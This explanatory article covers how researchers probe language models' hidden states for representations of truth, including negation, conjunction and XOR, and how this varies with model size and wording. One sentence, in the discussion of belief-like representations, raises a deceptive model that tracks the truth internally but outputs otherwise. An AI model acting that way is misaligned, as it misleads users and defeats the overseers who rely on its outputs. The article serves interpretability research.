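# How language models represent simple and complex logical statements, and how this varies with model size

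## What does it mean for a language model to represent a statement as true?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. After "The city of Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability. Sorting statements into true and false might help with this task, though the task doesn't require it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and, as a by-product, produced creatures that track the truth in some domains, some of the time.

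Researchers use probes to test whether models represent statements as true. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that receives some of the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence, but not the sentence itself. If the probe can tell true sentences from false ones, those numbers must contain information that correlates with truth. Researchers have run such tests on single facts, negations, statements joined by "and" or "or", claims about numbers and whole arguments, in models of different sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

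### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and gives each token a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 entries each.

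Every layer changes a hidden state in two steps. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $l$. In the account of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, both steps are additions:

$$m_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = m_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}\big(m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

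The first step, attention, brings in information from the tokens up to and including token $i$. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Because each step adds its output to the token's state, researchers also call this state the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

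The model computes the state at each token from only that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France." the state at "Paris" therefore cannot depend on "France", so it cannot hold the truth value of the sentence. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they read the final token because its state can depend on the whole sentence.

Experiments also support that choice. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time. Copying moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the prompt (where the model forms its answer),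 and the last word of the statement together with its full stop. The states at the end of the statement seem to hold a summary of the whole sentence. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes similar summaries of a text's emotional tone at commas and full stops.

It is more practical to read a model's internal state at the full stop than at the last word. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the states sometimes clustered by the word itself, so all the sentences ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or not. However, models don't always summarize a sentence at the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did so for statements about cities but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

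Researchers also have to choose which layer to study, so results from different studies often come from different depths. For each layer, Bao and colleagues divide the distance between the model's states for true and false statements by the spread within each group, then choose the layer with the highest ratio. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 12, counting from zero.

### Statements, connectives and arguments

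Most of this research uses "true" in a narrow sense. Marks and Tegmark use it to mean that a declarative sentence is factually correct. They exclude correct answers to questions, honesty about opinions, and obedience to an instruction such as "answer incorrectly".

An atomic statement makes one claim and contains no logical connective, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines a connective as something that joins sentences into a new compound sentence or modifies a single sentence to make a new one. By that definition "not" is also a connective, so "The city of Paris is not in France" is compound, though Bao and colleagues count negated statements as atomic. Polarity is the difference between a statement with "not" and one without.

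The truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts, and a truth table lists the result for every case:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | false |

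"Or" is inclusive here, so it allows both parts to be true. XOR, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one part is.

If A and B are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" is true only a quarter of the time, so a classifier that always answers "false" is 75% accurate. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by making each part of an "and" statement true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 71%, so that the whole statement is true half the time. For "or" statements, they get the same balance by making each part true about 29% of the time.

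An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, anything made of gold can travel through time, and therefore all toasters can travel through time. Every line is false, but the argument is valid. An argument can also be invalid when every line is true. While John Paul II was pope, it was true that all popes reside at the Vatican, that he resided at the Vatican, and that he was a pope. But the first two statements don't imply the third, since a gardener could also live at the Vatican. Validity depends on the form of the argument, while plausibility is whether the conclusion is true in the real world, regardless of the argument for it. A probe meant to detect one of these properties can easily pick up the other.

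### Three linear probes

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state and compares it with a threshold:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights, $b$ sets the threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The probe outputs "true" when $p(h)$ exceeds 0.5. The vector $w$ points in a direction in the space of hidden states, and when the probe separates true from false statements, this is its truth direction. The methods below differ in how $w$ is chosen.

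**Logistic regression** needs labelled statements, with $y=1$ for true and $y=0$ for false. It picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\big]$$

This quantity is small when the probe gives true statements high probabilities and false statements low ones. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

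**Mass-mean probing**, which Marks and Tegmark propose, involves no optimisation. It averages the states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

One might expect the two methods to agree. A toy case shows why they need not. Suppose hidden states had two entries, and truth shifted a state by $(1,0)$ for a true statement and $(-1,0)$ for a false one. Suppose also that a second feature, the fame of the city, shifted the state by $(2,2)$ for a famous city and $(-2,-2)$ for an obscure one. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ meet at 45 degrees, so they are not orthogonal. The four possible states are:

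| | Famous city | Obscure city |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False statement | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The true states average $(1,0)$ and the false ones $(-1,0)$, so the mass-mean direction is $(2,0)$, which points exactly along the truth direction in this toy model. But it is a poor classifier, because with the threshold at zero it uses only the sign of the first entry. It misclassifies two of the four statements, the false one about the famous city and the true one about the obscure city.

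Logistic regression instead finds the direction $(1,-1)$, which leaves the widest gap between the true and false states. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 1 for both true states and −1 for both false ones. Fame doesn't affect the result, because its direction, $(1,1)$, is at right angles to $(1,-1)$.

So logistic regression classifies better here, but its direction differs from the one in which the toy model stores truth. The difference matters for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states during processing to see whether its answer changes. Adding $(2,0)$ to the false, famous state $(1,2)$ gives $(3,2)$, the true, famous one. Adding $(1,-1)$, just enough to move the logistic-regression score from −1 to 1, gives $(2,1)$, which is true but half as famous.

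Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected mass-mean probe for classifying new statements of the kind it was trained on. It replaces $w$ with $\Sigma^{-1}w$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how the states spread around their group averages. They prove that logistic regression finds this corrected direction if both groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. In the toy case, adding random noise with variance 0.1 to each entry gives $\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4.1 & 4\\ 4 & 4.1\end{pmatrix}$ and a corrected direction proportional to $(4.1,-4)$, which is nearly $(1,-1)$.

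**Contrast-consistent search** (CCS) uses no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). One text in each pair must be true and the other false, but CCS has no information about which. The model's hidden states for the two texts also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, they subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No".

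The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of a consistency term plus a confidence term:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, and the confidence term penalises that. The confidence term has an idle solution of its own, since it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything. A few values show how the two work together:

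| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite meanings, so CCS can find an axis without determining which end is "true". When evaluating CCS, Burns and colleagues try both labellings and keep the more accurate one. To answer a question, they average the two estimates of the probability of "Yes", $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big)$. Across five models and ten data sets, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with a correction for any overall bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

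A deeper problem is that other properties flip along with truth between the members of a pair. One, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, is whether most Westerners believe the statement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) built settings in which CCS and similar methods found some other prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. Labels reduce this danger but don't remove it, because researchers need uncontroversial facts to label, and for those "true" and "widely believed" nearly always coincide.

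### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar statements

A probe's score on its own training examples means little, because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. One of Marks and Tegmark's data sets has 354 statements, while a probe on LLaMA-2-7B has a weight for each of the 4,096 entries in a hidden state. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held out of training. The in-domain score is the probe's score on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Transfer is its performance on a different kind of statement, such as negations after training on affirmative sentences. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it for examples outside its training set.

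A probe can be much more accurate on new items from the data set it was trained on than on other data sets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82.28% on new TruthfulQA items but averaged 54.44% on eight other data sets, where guessing gives 50%.

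Many studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so it depends on the ranking of the scores and not on a threshold. Along the mass-mean direction, each toy state's score is its first entry, which is 3 or −1 for the true statements and 1 or −3 for the false ones. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, all except −1 against 1, so the AUROC is 0.75, even though the accuracy at a threshold of zero was only 50%. The logistic-regression direction scores the true statement higher in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

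Suppose both probes are tested on a new kind of statement, where truth is represented as before but the second feature shifts states by $(0,2)$ or $(0,-2)$. The true states are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, and the false ones are $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The mass-mean probe ranks every true-false pair correctly, while the logistic-regression probe, which was perfect in-domain, drops to 0.75. A probe can therefore score perfectly in-domain even when its direction relies partly on accidental patterns in the training data.

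A probe with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than guessing. A probe with an AUROC near 0 separates the new statements almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Bao and colleagues count any transfer above 0.5 as a success, although a probe that scores 0.55 would be of little use.

### Decodable, computed, used

Inferring from a probe's high score that the model "knows" which statements are true conflates three claims that need separate evidence.

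In the weakest sense, a model represents a statement as true if a probe can decode the truth value from the model's internal state. Even this requires a check that the probe did not simply learn the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one such check, the control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its score from the real probe's score. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure, and more flexible probes do worse because they can memorise more. Some researchers still prefer the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains. The dispute is unresolved, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear and non-linear probes.

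Random labels are a better control for properties of single words than for properties of sentences. For truth, Bao and colleagues instead replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights. The probes' ability to separate true statements from false ones therefore depends on something the model learned in training, but the control doesn't show what that was. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be detecting the identity of the word. A truth probe could similarly be detecting how strongly "Paris" is associated with "France".

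The second claim is that the model has computed the truth value. For a compound statement, this is a stronger claim than that the truth value can be decoded. Suppose a hidden state holds one number for the truth of A and another for the truth of B. A linear probe can add the two numbers and apply a high threshold to classify "A and B" correctly, even though no part of the model has combined them. The probe could not do the same for XOR, because no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two numbers separates the true cases from the false ones.

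The third claim is that the model uses the truth value to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect this information as readily as information the model does use. Only interventions such as steering directly test whether the model uses the truth value. Belinkov's review shows that the results of interventions can be mixed for grammar. In one experiment, editing states along a probe's direction improved a model's handling of singular and plural, but in another, deleting information that probes could read well did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much.

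A model can answer wrongly even when it contains the information needed to answer correctly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model chooses the higher-scoring of two answers. The first answer always scores 0. The second scores −2 when the first answer is right and −1 when the second is right. The model therefore always gives the first answer and is wrong half the time, but the second score is enough to identify the right answer in every case.

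Herrmann and Levinstein would call a representation of truth belief-like only if it meets four conditions to a reasonable degree. First, the truth values decoded from the model should be mostly accurate on questions where the model ought to do well. Second, they should be coherent. A method that decodes values for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for their conjunction, and a statement and its negation should get opposite values. Third, the same method should work across subjects. Fourth, the model should use the values to work out what to write. This last condition is the hardest to test, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from an accurate record of what is true but would use it differently.

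## Do models separate simple true statements from false ones?

Probes usually separate simple true statements from false ones very well. It is less clear what they detect, because within any one set of statements, truth correlates with other properties, such as which words appear together or how predictable the sentence is. Some early probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they had learned something that merely correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark studied this problem in the LLaMA-2 models, using statements so simple that the models had very likely learned whether they were true.

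### Statements about cities, words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark generated most of their statements from templates. For each city on a list of cities with more than 500,000 people, they wrote one true and one false statement about which country it is in. They chose the incorrect countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than others. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous statements about Spanish translations by hand. The number comparisons use number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Three further data sets came from earlier research and are messier.

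Researchers can check such precautions by trying to predict the labels without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences in the statements. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Data set | Example | Label | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | 46% |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false | 65% |
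| Number comparisons ("larger") | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false | 99% |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | true | 53% |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | true | 62% |
| Factual recall | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | true | 53% |

The wording of a statement about a city or company is a poor guide to whether it is true, so a probe that classifies these statements well must use something the model has learned. Wording is a better guide for number comparisons, where 43 of the 44 statements ending in "larger than fifty-two" are true, and a classifier can learn such patterns from the labels. A high probe score on new number comparisons is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

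Bao and colleagues ran a complementary control, probing a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Its hidden states still depended on the words of the sentence but contained nothing learned from text, and probes on them did little better than guessing. The control covered only one model and one topic.

### From one topic to another

Marks and Tegmark chose which hidden states to read using the patching experiment in which they copied states from a run about Toronto into a run about Chicago. A group of states at the end of the statement affected the answer, and for LLaMA-2-13B they chose the deepest of these, at the full stop in layer 15. Patching copies everything a state holds, so patching alone can't show that a truth value is the part that affects the answer. For later analyses, they also removed the labelled examples from the prompt so that nothing in the text would lead the model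 to judge whether the statement was true.

They first examined the states with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. Plots of the top two directions showed true and false statements in separate groups in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. This was partly a result of the design, since the template and topic stay the same within each data set and truth is one of the few things left to vary. A more informative result was that in LLaMA-2-13B the first direction for the cities data set also separated true from false statements in other data sets, including the messier ones. The directions from different data sets did not always align, for example when statements contained "not".

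A stricter test is whether a probe trained on one topic works on another. Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean probes on number comparisons, some with "larger" and some with "smaller", and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were 97% accurate in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Garg trained a classifier on only the wording of the same comparisons, and it was 49% accurate on the same Spanish statements. The wording of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" doesn't help a classifier judge a statement about the meaning of "silla", so the model's representations of the two kinds of statement must have something in common.

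Training on both "larger" and "smaller" statements was important. In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe trained only on "larger" statements classified just 7% of "smaller" statements correctly, so it labelled most of them backwards. It may have learned whether the first number is bigger, which makes a "larger" statement true and a "smaller" statement false. When the training data includes both kinds, the first number is bigger in as many true statements as false ones, so this feature cancels out of the mass-mean direction. Marks and Tegmark found that adding such opposites to the training data also improved accuracy on unrelated topics.

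### Truth or probable text?

Language models estimate how probable a text is, so a probe might detect probability instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark found that in some data sets, the truth of a statement correlated strongly with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. A probe that detected only probability would look like a good truth probe on these statements.

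Among negated statements, true ones tend to be less probable than false ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability is −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations, so a probe that tracked probability would get most of these statements wrong. Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean probes on cities and negated cities together, then tested them on negated translations. The probes were 96% accurate in LLaMA-2-13B and 99% in LLaMA-2-70B.

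This evidence applies only to probes whose training data included negated statements. Probes trained only on affirmative city statements were 75% accurate on negated city statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter model. Those probes may well have relied partly on probability.

Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to detect how probable text is. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of ordinary, non-factual text and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe, trained to distinguish the two endings, did well on Spanish translations, where true statements are also probable. On other data sets, especially those where probable statements tend to be false, it did worse than guessing. The truth probes therefore can't simply be detecting how probable a statement is.

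Marks and Tegmark suggest a narrower explanation, which is harder to rule out. A model might represent "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China", before it represents anything as general as truth. Association would mislead a probe on negated translations just as probability would, so the high scores on those statements are evidence against both explanations. The experiments still can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

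### Early layers and missing facts

Later models also separate simple true statements from false ones well, but a probe's high accuracy at an early layer may not show that the model represents truth there. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On held-out statements about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got almost every negated statement wrong. Poulis and colleagues suspect that these early probes capture surface features and that the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true.

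*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers in the models and data sets it covers. The most accurate probes there were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separates true from false statements with the widest possible gap. Both were more accurate than a small neural network. The neural network can draw curved boundaries, so its lower accuracy suggests that a linear probe misses little of the information that separates the two groups.

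The separation also depends on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares two ways of reading truth from small language models, a full linear probe and a single axis. The axis is computed without training from the differences between the hidden states of matched true and false statements. The gap between the two methods grew with the proportion of facts that the model could not produce itself, so a single direction captures less of the truth signal where the model's knowledge is incomplete.

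### How training could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that learning to predict text produces a truth direction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

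They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. Among the events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, roughly twice as high. This is only indirect support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and the article can be wrong.

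Ravfogel and colleagues studied the idea in isolation by building an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. Both attributes in a text are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random.

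A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first pair can be certain of the second attribute if the first was correct, and can spread its probability over all the attributes if it was wrong. When there are many possible attributes, this check reduces the average prediction loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

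bits. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. It is never zero as long as some texts are true and some are false, so training always rewards the check.

The model that learns this language has a single attention layer followed by normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. In the simplest version, every token $z$ has one coordinate, $e_z$, that marks it as an input and another, $u_z$, that marks it as a prediction. Attention averages over the tokens so far. After training, the contribution of the first pair to the hidden state is proportional to

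$$\underbrace{\beta_1 u_{g(x)}-\alpha_1 e_x}_{\text{from } x}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2 u_y}_{\text{from } y}$$

where the four weights are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. The subject $x$ contributes the attribute that the model has memorised for it, $u_{g(x)}$, and subtracts itself. The attribute $y$ contributes the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself as a prediction. The sum therefore compares the memorised fact with the stated one. If the text gives the correct attribute, then $g(x)=y$ and the terms cancel, either partly or completely. If it gives a wrong one, all four terms remain.

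Suppose each of the four terms has size 1 and the state at $y$ also holds two other entries of size 1, one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. After a true pair, the four terms cancel and the state has length $\sqrt{2}$. After a false pair, they do not cancel and the length is $\sqrt{2+4}=\sqrt{6}$. Normalisation divides every entry by the length, so the position entry becomes $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$ after a true pair and $1/\sqrt{6}\approx 0.41$ after a false one. A linear probe can then tell whether the pair is true from the position entry alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones.

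The same rescaling helps the model predict $y'$. By the time it reaches $x'$, the model has also retrieved the memorised attribute $g(x')$. If the first pair was correct, the vector contains little else, so normalisation scales the attribute up and the model predicts it confidently. The prediction is less confident after a wrong pair because the leftover terms take up part of the vector's fixed length.

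Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and $\rho=0.99$, and it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute almost with certainty, even after a wrong first pair. The linear truth signal appeared abruptly much later, around 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after wrong pairs. This order makes sense, because a model can't compare a statement with a fact it hasn't memorised. The signal took longer to appear when 99.9% of the texts were true, and it never appeared when all of them were. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

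Tests on pretrained models support parts of this account. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a sentence about which language someone speaks was about 4.5 times more probable after true sentences than after false ones. Linear probes on the same kind of sentence were more than 95% accurate in all middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developer, EleutherAI, released copies saved throughout training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how accurately a probe classified the preceding sentences as all true or all false.

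| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the two phases overlap, and the truth signal grows while the model is still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation creates it. The tests therefore support the idea that models learn to track the truth of the surrounding text, but not that they do so through the same mechanism as the one-layer model.

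In the artificial language, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often follows a given subject. A model that learned from real text in this way would mark a widespread misconception as true.

### Changes of wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that the separation depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training text. They added typos or stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements. In a transfer test, an old probe may fail simply because it learned the wrong direction, but if a newly trained probe also does badly, the hidden states probably separate true from false less clearly.

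They measured how unfamiliar a statement is to a model by its perplexity. For a statement with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is low when the model gives each token a high probability. For one model with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with low perplexity tend to contain phrases common in that data.

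In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes, non-linear probes and direct questions to the model all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on unaltered true-false statements. All three did worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues report this decline as a standardised slope, with more negative values for faster declines. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for direct questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the slope for the non-linear probe was −1.76. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the decline.

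Perplexity doesn't explain everything either. Translation reduced the AUROC sharply even though it barely changed the perplexity. Negation changed neither, so newly trained probes could separate negated statements as well as affirmative ones. The effect also varied between models. On the true-false statements, the slope for the non-linear probe ranged from −0.07 in Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

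Some of the decline may come from the method. A few random character changes can make a city's name unrecognisable, so the statement loses content as well as its familiar form. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a garbled sentence, a probe at the original layer would miss the result. The near-zero slope in Gemma-3-4B shows that the decline is not inevitable, but the results as a whole show that near-perfect scores on tidy sentences don't guarantee similar scores on other text.

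Earlier work had partly solved a related problem, the failure of probes on unfamiliar data sets. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on eight other data sets. They then trained new probes on 41 data sets, none of which included the kinds of task in the eight test sets. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, average accuracy on the test sets rose from 54% to 69% for logistic regression and from 51% to 70% for mass-mean probes, compared with 65% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. In Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe reached 77%.

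The variety of data sets used for training mattered far more than the number of examples from each, and ten examples per data set worked about as well as 800. This would be expected if a probe trained on a single data set learns that set's accidental patterns, which stop being useful once the training data include many data sets with different patterns. Liu and colleagues read the result as evidence for a shared representation of truth. However, their probes combined the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, often from several layers, so the result doesn't establish a single truth direction in the hidden states of one layer.

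It also doesn't resolve the problem Haller and colleagues raised, because varied training data can help a probe find a distinction that the hidden states contain but can't restore one that a change of wording has removed. The 70% accuracy is far below the scores on template sentences about cities, although some of that gap must come from questions the models could not answer.

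## Which logical combinations can a linear probe read without the model computing them?

A linear probe may score well on statements joined by "and" or "or" by combining the parts itself, even if the model hasn't combined them. It can't do this for XOR. The same limit applies to negation, which is a kind of XOR because a statement is true when either the underlying claim is true or the statement negates it, but not both.

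### AND and OR, but not XOR

Suppose one direction in a hidden state holds $a$, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and another direction holds $b$ for B in the same way. The four possible cases are the corners of a square:

| $(a, b)$ | $a+b$ | A and B | A or B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | false | false | false |
| (0, 1) | 1 | false | true | true |
| (1, 0) | 1 | false | true | true |
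| (1, 1) | 2 | true | true | false |

A threshold of 1.5 on $a+b$ gives AND, and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. For XOR, the true cases have a sum of 1 and the false ones have sums of 0 and 2, so no single threshold separates them.

Changing the weights doesn't let a linear probe read XOR. Suppose the probe outputs "true" when $w_1a+w_2b$ exceeds $t$. To get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right, both $w_1$ and $w_2$ must exceed $t$, so $w_1+w_2$ exceeds $2t$. To get (0, 0) right, $t$ can't be negative, so $2t$ is at least $t$. The score at (1, 1), $w_1+w_2$, therefore also exceeds $t$, and the probe wrongly outputs "true". The probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by using the OR threshold. When the four cases are equally common, the baseline for XOR is therefore 75%, not 50%.

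A linear probe could read XOR if the hidden state also contained a number $c$ that is 1 when A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, because $a+b-2c$ equals XOR in all four cases. But no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ produces $c$. Computing it takes a nonlinear step, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A probe that reads XOR well is therefore evidence that the model has combined information about A and B somewhere, though not necessarily to compute XOR.

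AND and OR are easy only when the hidden state holds $a$ and $b$ cleanly, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out. Suppose A is true whenever the first entry of a state is positive, and B whenever the second is:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | (1, 1) | (5, −1) |
| A false | (−1, 5) | (−1, −1) |

One linear probe can read A perfectly, and another can read B. But the state for "both true" is exactly the average of the other three states, so any weighted sum gives it the average of their scores, and no threshold can separate it from them. Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, which requires a readout to be within a small error $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 on every input. The sum of two such readouts is within $2\varepsilon$ of 0, 1 or 2, so the thresholds above work whenever $\varepsilon$ is below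 a quarter.

### Negation as an XOR

The truth of a statement that may contain "not" depends on whether the underlying fact holds and whether "not" is present.

| Statement | Fact holds | "Not" present | Statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Italy. | no | yes | yes |

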